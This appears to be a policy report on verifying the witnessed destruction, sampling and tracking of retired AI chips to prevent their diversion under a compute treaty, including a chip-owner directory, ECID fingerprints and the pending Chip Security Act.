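The required size of the pieces is less settled. The Defense Demilitarization Program Office's *Defense Demilitarization Procedural Guidance* (2022) has diagrams of where to cut a machine gun and limits pieces of camouflage netting to four inches by four inches. For military electronics, it gives no size and requires only that nobody can restore the item or use it to identify related parts, though reducing everything to scrap is the preferred method.

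The US National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) gives piece sizes for some materials. The limit is 50 millimeters for computer monitors and 5 for paper, while pieces of magnetic tape should be about 2. For solid-state devices, which include memory chips, the manual refers users to a list of approved machines. The A100's processor die is roughly 29 millimeters on a side, so it could stay whole under the monitor limit. A 5-millimeter limit would break every processor die and every HBM stack, which is about a centimeter across. At 2 millimeters, the processor alone would become about 200 pieces, which is safer than necessary for most purposes and makes the pieces harder to examine.

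The NSA's rules are also a poor model because their purpose is to remove data. They let users sanitize DRAM, the type of memory in an HBM stack, by cutting its power for an hour, after which it works as well as before. Someone could truthfully certify that they had sanitized an HBM stack and then sell it, so a certificate for an AI chip has to state that the chip can no longer function.

Burning is another approved method, at temperatures above 500°C for solid-state devices. Silicon melts at about 1,400°C, so a die would probably stop working but stay intact, and an inspector couldn't tell by looking whether it still worked. Crushing or shredding causes visible damage. The Department of Defense also warns that fire alone may not fully destroy an item.

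Even a detailed definition can leave room for dispute. Baker notes that in 2001 Russia questioned whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile under START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Governments could make similar disputes over chips less likely by agreeing on photographs and physical samples of acceptable debris before anyone destroys a batch.

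### Reading the chip's number

A witness needs to know which chip went into the shredder. A sticker is weak evidence of that, and the processor's ECID is better. nacicankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* explains that the factory writes this number during the wafer test by blowing tiny one-time fuses in the silicon. An inspector can later read it without opening the package, by connecting an inexpensive adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board.

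Changing the number stored in a chip's fuses is much harder than reading it. Someone with electrical access could garble the number by blowing more fuses, but couldn't change it to any number they liked because they couldn't restore fuses already blown. To do that, they would have to open the package and edit the circuit with a focused ion beam, and laboratories can look for traces of such work.

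Checking a chip's ECID has three practical problems even when the chip works. The post infers from industry practice that TSMC's AI chips have ECIDs, but TSMC has not confirmed this. Manufacturers also often lock the test ports of finished products to protect their designs, so the supplier might have to provide a reader or a password. Finally, other electronics could send a copy of the ECID, so an inspector also has to remove the cooler and look at the package. Some newer chips hold a secret key and can use it to answer a fresh challenge, which is stronger evidence than an ECID.

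A dead chip may not respond at all. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on finding secretly altered chips, describes the same difficulty with chips that an examination has partly destroyed, because their secrets can no longer prove which chips they were. The participants suggested using a physical watermark in the hardware instead, but they did not develop the idea or settle on another method.

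Many apparently dead modules only have a fault on the board, so a technician should first try to power the chip in a test fixture. If the chip doesn't power up, an inspector can compare the package markings with a record made when the chip was healthy, if one exists. X-ray or infrared images might confirm that the package contains the right kind of processor. In principle, a laboratory could also open the package and read the fuses under a microscope, though probably only for a few chips per batch.

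Confirming the type of chip is not enough, because the holder could present a factory reject of the same model for destruction and keep a working one. The reject is real silicon and may never have entered the count, which makes it an ideal dummy. Some rejects are easier to identify because plants usually lift the good dies off a cut wafer and leave the bad ones stuck to the film underneath, where their positions still show which dies they are. A witness who sees the film go into the shredder can compare it with the test record.

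The State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) sets out how each side had to eliminate weapons under START. If inspectors could not determine what type of missile was inside a canister, the side that owned it had to resolve the question, if necessary by taking the missile out.

A similar rule for chips would put the burden on the holder. Inspectors could watch the destruction of an unidentified chip but would not remove any particular chip from the count, so a holder with many unidentified chips would have a growing number of units to explain. To be fair to honest operators, the treaty could allow a small share of unreadable chips, based on how often chips normally fail that way. No published figure exists for that share.

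### Sealing and moving the batch

An identified chip can still disappear on the way to the shredder. US rules on narcotics address the same risk. Under eCFR's *Destruction of Controlled Substances*, a company that takes drugs to an outside site for destruction must send two employees with them. The vehicle must go directly to the site, without unnecessary stops, and the two employees must handle or watch the drugs until nobody can recover them.

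AI chips could travel under the same rule, with a numbered seal on each container. A good seal shows whether anyone has opened the container since the inspector closed it, but not what was inside, so the inspector has to identify the chips before sealing them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses seals on this scale. According to Baker, it verified 25,000 of them in 2019 and 2020. Baker would also put cameras and GPS devices on vehicles that carry AI chips.

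Destroying the chips on site would avoid transporting them. Some companies already shred hard drives in trucks at a customer's site, and a truck with a suitable machine could shred chips at a data center. But inspectors would have to travel to many places, whereas a few fixed facilities could have permanent cameras and trained staff.

### Checking a sample before the shredder

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large batch as carefully as they would like, but random checks work well. Suppose a share f of the chips on the list are false, meaning that they are missing or that dummies have replaced them. If an inspector checks n chips at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is

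chance of missing = (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to be 5% or less.

| False share of the batch | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 18% | 16 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The top row is the share of devices that Apple says its Canadian recycler diverted. If Apple had asked to see 16 devices, picked at random by serial number from those that should still have been at the plant, it would probably have discovered a fraud of that size within a day. For a given share, batch size hardly affects the number of checks needed, so 299 checks are about as good for 100,000 chips as for 10,000.

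For a treaty, however, the number of missing chips matters more than the share. The number of checks needed is roughly three times the size of the pool, divided by the number of false write-offs that inspectors want to be able to detect. If 1,000 of the 825,000 units that leave each year were falsely written off, inspectors would need about 2,500 checks worldwide. If 100 were, they would need about 25,000, which is about the number of seals that the IAEA verified. Baker uses a similar formula for chips in service and gets 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year, but assumes a future with 2.5 billion chips and a required detection rate of 90%.

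These figures assume that a check always exposes a false chip. If the inspector misses a dummy half the time, a batch with 1% false chips needs 598 checks instead of 299. If dummies always pass, as they allegedly did in the Supermicro audit, no number of checks will expose them. Opening the cooler on a few hundred chips is therefore a better test than scanning the stickers on all of them.

Honest mistakes can also cause mismatches. If typing errors and swapped boards give 0.5% of a truthful owner's chips the wrong number, an inspector making 299 checks would find at least one mismatch 78% of the time. A mismatch should therefore lead to more checks before anyone makes an accusation.

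Inspectors have to sample the chips before shredding, because they can check a chip against the list only while it is whole. An inspector can ask for chip number 4,071, open the module and read its ECID. After shredding, nobody can find that chip in a ton of fragments or tell from the debris whether a chip was missing from the batch. The NSA's procedure would make counting even harder, because it calls for removing labels before destruction and recommends mixing the remains. These steps protect secrets, and an AI chip facility could still take them after the checks.

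The owner must not know in advance which chips the inspector will choose, so the inspector should draw the sample only after the owner has submitted the list and sealed the batch. The workshop notes propose drawing it with a public source of random numbers that neither side can control. After the check, all the chips should go straight into the machine while the inspector watches, because an owner who got them back could still swap them.

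### Choosing the witnesses

The American rule for destroying controlled drugs requires two employees to witness the destruction in person. They sign a form under penalty of perjury, and the company keeps it for at least two years, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's instructions for the form, *Destruction of Controlled Substances*. Requiring two witnesses makes theft harder because a thief needs a partner. But both witnesses work for the company that holds the drugs, and the company sends the form to the agency only if asked, so the rule does less to stop diversion by the company itself than theft by an employee.

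When a contractor destroys items for the Department of Defense, one person certifies that they destroyed the items or watched it happen. A government employee, generally at a higher level, then verifies this and signs the same certificate. A false signature is a felony. If the government employee can't be there, they may inspect the remains instead, but only if the chain of custody has no gaps.

Customs officers could serve as outside witnesses when a chip factory destroys scrap. Many Asian factories hold bonded goods, on which they have not yet paid import duty, so a false report of scrapping can cost the government tax. Under rules published by Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, companies in some industrial parks manage bonded goods, including semi-finished products, through ledgers and under customs control. A related law lets the ministry's responsible authority decide how companies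 dispose of scrap, so it doesn't guarantee that a customs officer will watch.

Taiwan's rules for goods that fail an official inspection include an exception to such supervision. The owner needs approval to open the seal and must normally do it under supervision, but the Ministry of Economic Affairs allows officials to stay away when the owner is returning the goods abroad. The owner must then submit a copy of the export certificate. An AI chip being returned to a supplier might be exempt from supervision in the same way.

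Customs officers would be little help if their own government were hiding chips. This applies to bonded factories in both China and Taiwan, and an American official would be no better able to reassure China about American chips. START solved this problem by having inspectors from the other side watch the destruction.

| Precedent | Who watches | Whom the witness is independent of |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs destroyed by their holder | Two of the holder's employees | Nobody |
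| US military equipment destroyed by a contractor | The contractor and a government employee | The contractor |
| Scrap in a bonded factory | Customs officers, where the rules require it | The factory |
| Missiles under START | Inspectors from the other country and a local escort | The holder and its government |

START also protected the owner's secrets. Before inspectors arrived, the owner could remove the warheads and guidance electronics, as long as the missile remained identifiable. The owner of an AI server could similarly remove the drives and erase the module's control software, so that an inspector would see little of commercial value.

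The number of items is a bigger difference. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles in total under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range weapons, whereas 825,000 chips a year is more than 2,200 every day. Inspectors would have to watch chips in batches and rely on cameras between visits. Cameras alone are less reliable than inspectors because staff can move items out of view, as workers at Apple's recycler allegedly did.

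Workers at the facility are another source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain to work because their value depends on how many people know about the fraud and how loyal they are. A facility that diverts thousands of chips would probably need help from drivers, machine operators and clerks, but someone who removes ten might not need any help.

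### Examining the remains

Weighing the debris is easy but reveals little. The A100's processor has an area of 8.26 square centimeters. If it is as thick as a standard wafer, about 0.0775 centimeters, and silicon has a density of 2.33 grams per cubic centimeter, the die weighs

8.26 × 0.0775 × 2.33 ≈ 1.5 grams

Assuming the whole module weighs a kilogram, the processor accounts for 0.15% of the weight. Removing 50 processors from a batch of 1,000 modules would reduce the total weight of 1,000 kilograms by 75 grams. Dust left on the floor could account for that difference, and anyone who substituted dummy chips could match the weight exactly.

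Measuring the silicon is more promising. A thousand A100 processors have a total area of 0.83 square meters, and a laboratory could estimate how much of that is present in a sample of the debris. It would first have to separate the chip fragments from the circuit boards, whose glass fiber also contains silicon, and then allow for the memory dies and any silicon in the base of the package. Someone could hide a shortfall by adding plain wafers or old chips, so the laboratory would also need to examine the circuits under a microscope. A fragment two millimeters wide still has a recognizable pattern. With reference images from the maker, an examiner could probably identify the design, but not the individual chip unless the fragment contained the fuses.

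START's method suggests a way around this. Many missile parts only had to be cut into two roughly equal pieces, so inspectors could still identify them. For some launch canisters, the cut also had to avoid the joints between sections, so the owner couldn't simply put them back together.

A facility could destroy AI packages in two stages. A press would first crack each package through the silicon, and an inspector would count the broken packages and keep a few for a laboratory. The rest would then go into a shredder. A single straight cut would not be enough, because it can't go through the processor and all six HBM stacks around it. Nobody has published a test of this on AI chips, and cracking a package might damage the fuses that identify it.

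START required the owner of a demolished missile silo to leave it visible to satellites for 90 days before filling it in. Keeping the debris from AI chips under seal for a similar period would be cheap, and it would let inspectors re-examine it if a chip from the batch turned up elsewhere.

### Taking the chip off the count

Most owners probably write a chip off when they hand it to a recycler, before it is destroyed. Under the START arms control treaty, a silo under demolition still counted as containing a missile until the demolition reached the required depth, and a mobile missile counted until inspectors had watched its elimination. The leader of the inspection team and a member of the host country's escort then signed a factual report of what the team had seen.

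The treaty also required each side to report changes in its numbers within five days. For mobile missiles, the report included the unique identifier, according to the State Department's *Notification Protocol*. A chip treaty could use the same sequence and add each destroyed chip's ECID to a permanent list. The list would be only as reliable as the production records behind it, which would also need protection against tampering.

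START's test was whether the owner had carried out the listed steps, whereas the IAEA judges the result. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, safeguards on nuclear material end when the agency determines that the material has been used up, is too diluted to be useful, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". For AI chips, listed steps are easier to agree on and leave less to argue about when the chips are destroyed. Judging the result is more useful for unusual cases, such as chips damaged in a fire that can't go through the normal procedure.

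### Chips that disable themselves

A chip that destroys itself on command is a possible alternative to shredding. Engineers from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell have demonstrated part of this idea on a test chip, according to Harper's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'*. Tiny manufacturing differences give each chip a unique electronic fingerprint, which it uses to produce an encryption key. The engineers built two ways to ruin the circuit by raising the voltage. One pushes metal atoms out of place until a connection breaks. The other puts 2.5 volts on transistors meant for less than 1 volt, which wears them out almost at once.

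The test chip was not an AI chip, and the damage is to the circuit that holds the key. Losing the key might disable an AI processor that can't start without it, but an adversary that knew the design well might find a way around the missing key. The HBM stacks would still work either way.

Verification is the weaker point. A chip that has destroyed its fingerprint can no longer prove which chip it is, so an inspector would have the same problem as with a dead chip. The chip could send a signed message just before destroying the circuit, but that would prove only that it had received the command.

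Self-disabling chips would be most useful against thieves and dishonest recyclers. If an owner disabled a server's processors before handing it over, the recycler would have much less to gain from selling them. The owner might then not need a witness to protect itself, but would still want one to show compliance with a treaty. However, someone who gained control of the disabling command could destroy a rival's data center. Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve their use.

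### What a trial could measure

No published test on AI chips shows how many failed modules would still have a readable ECID, whether inspectors can tell a good dummy from a real package, or how well a laboratory can estimate the number of processors in mixed debris. Baker, Kulp and colleagues call for pilot programs and for tests in which people try to defeat the checks. Retired servers would be a cheap place to start, because some owners already pay to destroy them.

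For such a trial, the workshop notes usefully suggest secretly planting altered chips to see whether examiners report them. A company could hide 20 dummies among 500 real modules, have inspectors check them all, and put the share they find into the sampling formula. If they find 18, a batch with 1% false chips needs about 332 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one, slightly more than the 299 needed if inspectors never missed a false chip. If they find only 5, it needs about 1,200, and better training or equipment would probably be cheaper than the extra checks.

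## Which records would expose false write-offs, and what would they cost?

Inspectors at a shredder can check only the chips people bring them, so they won't see a chip that its owner reports as lost or keeps after a warranty claim. Detecting these cases requires a record that follows each chip through sales, repairs and storage, and a rule for when a gap in that record is suspicious.

### A directory of chip owners

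Researchers have proposed a chip-owner directory that links each AI chip's permanent number to its current owner. Monitoring would start at the chip factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Each company in the supply chain would be responsible for the wafers, dies or packages it held, and the last recorded holder would have to explain any that went missing. The chip's final owner would be listed in the directory and would have to report if the chip was damaged or resold. A group of governments would oversee the system, and inspectors would test it by asking to see randomly chosen chips.

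Under the proposal, the governments can open an investigation if one owner loses a large number of chips or says that many were destroyed beyond recognition. This rule would work for a warehouse fire but not for an owner who writes off five chips a week, because each report is small even though the total reaches 260 in a year. A better trigger would be each owner's total losses over several years.

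Both the seller and the buyer need to report each sale. If only the seller reports, it can name a buyer that never received the chip. A buyer's confirmation prevents that when the buyer is honest, but a front company will confirm whatever the seller reports. In the Supermicro case, the directory would have contained the same false information as Company-1's papers.

### A fingerprint of the factory's list

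A directory also needs a trustworthy list of existing chips. A foundry employee could help smugglers by deleting a diverted chip from the production database. nacicankaya illustrates the insider risk with a case from August 2025, when Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of manufacturing secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images.

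The post proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of ECIDs, the numbers written into the dies. The method relies on a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from any piece of data. Changing one digit of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can practically find other data that gives the same one. A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. For a list of four chips, A to D, it works like this:

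1. TSMC calculates a hash for each chip's number.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and calculates a new hash from the pair, then does the same for C and D.
3. It joins the two results and calculates a final hash, called the root.
4. It publishes the root and keeps everything else private.

If someone later deletes chip C or alters its number, the calculation no longer produces the published root. To prove that C was on the list, TSMC shows an inspector C's number, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The inspector repeats the calculation and compares the result with the published root. Doubling the length of the list adds only one hash to the proof, so 25 hashes are enough for 22 million chips.

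TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch, without revealing the batch's size, so competitors would not learn how many chips it makes. Web browsers already rely on the same technique to check websites' security certificates, and public logs built this way have recorded over 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. nacicankaya says the fingerprint would cost practically nothing, which is probably true of the computing. An ECID typically encodes the chip's wafer and position, so someone who received the hash of D as part of a proof might guess D's number by trying likely ones. TSMC can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

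The root proves that the list has not changed since a certain date, but not that it was complete, although nacicankaya thinks it far-fetched that a factory would make unlisted chips before anyone had a reason to hide them. The root also doesn't show where a chip went, so a chip in Virginia and one smuggled to Shenzhen have the same kind of entry. The post points to a 2019 scheme that would fill part of this gap, in which each company digitally signs for a chip's ECID when it takes delivery. The signature identifies who accepted responsibility for the chip, but the company may have signed without opening the box.

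Two additions would make the fingerprint more useful against false write-offs. If each entry included the die's test result, nobody could later relabel a good die as a reject to cover a theft. Publishing a separate root for the list of destroyed chips would stop an official from quietly removing a chip's number after the chip turned up.

### Six states for a chip

Most gaps in warranty returns arise because a chip has an owner but no clear status. A directory could give each chip one of six statuses. The time limits below are examples, chosen to be longer than the delays Nvidia's support employee described for ordinary returns.

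| State | Who answers for the chip | What ends the state | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | The operator | A fault, sale or retirement | None, with spot checks |
| Awaiting return | The customer | The repair line reads the chip's number | 30 days |
| In repair | The repair company | The chip passes its tests or fails for good | 90 days |
| Spare | Whoever runs the storeroom | Installation in a named server | None, with a count every three months |
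| Awaiting destruction | The owner | Witnessed destruction | 180 days |
| Destroyed | Nobody | Nothing | Permanent |

Four rules connect the states. A warranty case stays open until the old chip arrives at the repair line or a witness sees it destroyed. A repaired module gets a new serial number only if the record links it to the old one. A chip that stays in one state longer than allowed is counted as "unexplained". If a destroyed chip's number reappears anywhere, the directory raises an alarm.

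These rules would expose the ninth chip that a customer has after an advance replacement. Until the carrier collects the faulty chip, the directory lists it as awaiting return. If the customer misses the deadline and pays the invoice, the chip becomes a spare. A customer with a contract to keep faulty parts would have to list the chip as either "spare" or "awaiting destruction". In every case the chip remains in the count, and an inspector can ask to see it.

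The number of chips in each state is also informative. Over a long period,

average number in a state = arrivals per day × average days spent there

A site that sends back 500 chips a year, each after a wait of 20 days, should have about 27 awaiting return at any time. If the directory lists 80 for months, either returns are taking about 58 days or someone is listing chips as awaiting return without sending them back. The reason may be innocent, such as an operator that delays its swaps, but an inspector would have grounds to check that site's storeroom.

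The alarm costs little because it only searches a list, but somebody first has to read the chip's number. Software may soon provide more readings. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign cloud companies that specialize in AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). If Nvidia compared those readings with a list of destroyed chips, a recycler could no longer safely sell those chips to such companies. A hidden data center would not run the software, so the alarm is mainly a defense against thieves and dishonest contractors.

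### What failure statistics add

An owner can follow every rule on paper and still lie about which chips have failed. The yearly total offers a check. Suppose a site has 10,000 modules and normally scraps 3% of them a year. It should report about 300. If modules fail independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves the total, is

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

An inspector might investigate any site more than three standard deviations above 300, which means above 351. An honest site would exceed that threshold roughly once in 700 years. If the world's 22 million H100-equivalents were all in sites of this size, there would be about three false alarms a year, few enough to investigate properly.

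A dishonest site can still hide an average of about 50 false write-offs a year without setting off the alarm. It knows its real failures before it files the report, so it can add 70 false ones in a year with 280 failures and 30 in a year with 320. The draft treaty limits an undeclared cluster to 16 H100s, so one site could supply an illegal cluster every year.

Pooling records from several sites or years narrows the gap, because false write-offs add up across them while chance variation grows only with the square root of the number of modules.

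| Reports added together | Expected write-offs | Alarm margin | False write-offs that can pass, per site per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one year | 300 | 51 | 51 |
| One site, four years | 1,200 | 102 | 26 |
| 25 sites, one year | 7,500 | 256 | 10 |
| 25 sites, four years | 30,000 | 512 | 5 |

Pooling data from all 25 sites helps catch a company or government that cheats a little at every site. But it can hide cheating at a single site, because 200 false write-offs there would be far above that site's own margin but within the margin for all 25. An inspector should therefore test each site separately as well as the pooled data.

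As with warranty claims, the test's accuracy depends on the assumed failure rate. If the true rate were 3.2%, 25 honest sites would report about 8,000 write-offs and be wrongly flagged. A government that persuaded inspectors to accept 3.2% when the true rate was 3% could hide 500 chips a year at those sites, and pooling more sites would not help. Faulty batches also make the test less reliable. If the true rate differs between honest sites by about half a percentage point, the standard deviation for one site rises from 17 to about 53 write-offs, and about 158 false write-offs can go undetected. Inspectors can reduce this variation by comparing sites that have the same chip model, of the same age, doing similar work. Even then, an unusual total can only help inspectors decide where to make physical checks, because it doesn't show which write-offs are false.

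### Cost, delay and secrecy

The semiconductor industry has objected that closer tracking may not work. In March 2026 its American trade association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says the company's representatives privately told him they could of course do it. Newsroom America reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. The dispute is about locating chips remotely. A directory of each chip's owner and status needs no new technology, since suppliers already issue serial numbers and log repairs.

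Records are much quicker to introduce than new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical methods for controlling AI chips and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty, such as an on-chip meter that counts calculations, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

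On a rough estimate, the running costs would probably be modest. The 25,000 yearly checks needed to detect about 100 false write-offs would cost $25 million at $1,000 each, an invented figure. If each of the 825,000 yearly exits also required four directory entries, at $10 of staff time per entry, that would add $33 million. The total of $58 million a year would be less than 0.01% of the value of the installed chips, which is about $680 billion at $31,000 per H100-equivalent. Building the database and connecting it to each company's systems would cost extra, perhaps a lot for a supplier that still handles returns by email and spreadsheet.

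Delay could cost operators more than paperwork does. If a supplier had to receive the faulty chip before shipping a new one, and the whole server stood idle for two weeks, an operator would lose about $5,600 in rent on eight H100s at late-2025 prices, or over $19,000 on eight B300s. The rule on returns avoids this loss by letting the replacement ship at once while the case stays open.

Failure rates are more sensitive, and suppliers don't publish them because a competitor could use them in a sales pitch and investors might panic over a bad quarter. A confidential inspectorate could receive the figures and publish only whether a site had passed. Merkle trees help here too, because a supplier could build one from its repair log, publish the root, and later open only the entries that inspectors ask about. Someone independent would still have to know the normal failure rate. Governments will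 probably resist disclosure most for military chips, because their failure records could reveal how many there are and how heavily they are used.

Small owners also have a fair complaint, since a university with four chips gains little from filing reports. The directory could exempt owners with fewer chips than a set limit, as long as the seller recorded the sale and any large buyer put the chip back on the list. But someone could collect chips from many exempt owners, as smugglers already do with used gaming cards. The limit would have to count all the chips that one person or company ultimately controls, including through shell companies.

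A refundable deposit might encourage owners to keep their entries current. If a chip's maker paid a deposit of 5% of the price, and the current registered owner received it in five yearly installments, each installment for a $31,000 chip would be $310. That is enough to get an honest owner to fill in a form, but it would hardly deter someone who could sell the chip illegally for thousands.

Ansari argues that hardware controls on AI chips should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because complete protection against tampering is unrealistic. The same standard suits a directory. It can require an owner who reports a write-off to produce a chip, a repair record or a witness, any of which can expose a false report, though it can't stop the owner from filing one. The argument is weaker for a state that needs only a few hundred chips and can spread its false write-offs over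 many sites.

### Shredding against tracked resale

Shredding all old chips would be the simplest way to prevent their diversion. It would also shorten the directory, since a destroyed chip needs no further inspections, while a resold one may pass through several owners and need checking for years.

Shredding chips that could be resold destroys useful machines. If 5% of resold A100s ended up with forbidden users (the middle diversion rate assumed earlier), an inspectorate would have to shred 20 chips, worth $3,650 each, to prevent one diversion. That would destroy $73,000 of hardware. Startups and universities that can't afford new chips would lose a source of cheap ones. Under a treaty that capped production, members might also demand permission to make replacements.

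Compulsory shredding would also increase the temptation to cheat, because an owner who complied would give up a working chip's whole black-market price. If the owner could lawfully sell the chip for $3,650, complying would mean giving up only the difference between the two prices.

Electronic waste is a smaller objection than it sounds, at least by weight. If each module weighs a kilogram, 825,000 modules weigh 825 metric tons, less than a quarter of the weight of the monitors that one recycler, Total Reclaim, secretly exported. The greater environmental harm probably comes from the energy, water and chemicals that factories use to replace chips that still worked.

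Broken chips are different because an honest owner loses almost nothing by destroying a broken A100, while a diverter gives up the roughly $4,050 it might fetch in China. A sensible rule would require witnessed destruction of chips that the supplier's repair line can't or won't fix, and let owners sell working chips to buyers in the directory. Owners would then have an incentive to describe broken chips as working to sell them, but this wouldn't harm the count because those chips would still be included in it.

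### US law in December 2026

American law has no such directory. Export rules can require a license to resell an advanced chip abroad, and License Exception RPL requires old parts to be exchanged one-for-one with new ones, but neither rule tracks a chip from owner to owner. The European Union's AI Act is no substitute, because its extra duties depend on how much computing power a company used to train a model, and Ansari notes that regulators rely on the companies' own figures.

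The Chip Security Act would go further, though successive drafts have required less. The original bill of May 2025 would have required license holders to promptly report any credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its approved location, had reached another user or had been tampered with, according to the text published by the House Select Committee on China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman criticized that version for extending the deadline for chips to have security mechanisms from 180 days to one year, and for letting the government decide whether to keep a record of each exported chip.

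A later, more detailed text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), was offered in June 2026 as an addition to the House defense bill. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and current user of each exported chip and to demand the information it needs from anyone who designs, sells or transfers the chip. The duty to report suspicious chips, which was compulsory in the March version, is now one that the final regulations "may include".

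The table sets out what current rules and the June text would require for chips abroad.

| Event | Current export rules | The June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| A chip breaks | No separate proof of destruction for AI chips replaced under RPL | No specific rule |
| A customer returns a chip for replacement | Under RPL, the old part must go back or be destroyed | No specific rule |
| An owner resells a chip | A license, depending on the chip, buyer and destination | A security mechanism, and possibly an entry in the government's record |

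Repair and disposal appear in only one of the compliance options. Under that option, an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, could periodically attest that all its chips are accounted for. It would first have to certify that it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. The repair condition covers only work that the company does or directly supervises, so it appears to leave out modules sent to the supplier for repair. The text does not define disposal or require anyone to witness it.

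Some of the law's exclusions matter for write-offs. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a recycler in California could falsely certify their destruction without breaking this law. They would not bind a factory that only makes chips to other firms' designs, so TSMC would have no duty under the law to preserve or publish its list of ECIDs. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, including most gaming cards, would also be exempt.

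One provision might expose false write-offs unintentionally. It would let the department require companies to report whenever a security mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. A chip that answers location signals stops answering when it breaks or is shredded. Unless the regulations exempted such chips, the reports would amount to a list of write-offs abroad, and officials could ask for evidence about each one. If broken chips were exempt, smugglers could easily claim that a diverted chip had stopped answering because it broke.

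Congress had not passed the bill by December 4, 2026. According to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a Senate amendment to the defense bill was due to include the chip bill in July. Faisal reports that the Senate Banking chair's endorsement on December 3 was the last approval negotiators needed to attach it to the final package, but they had not yet released the text. If Congress passes the bill in December with the June deadlines, the first security mechanisms would be required by December 2027.
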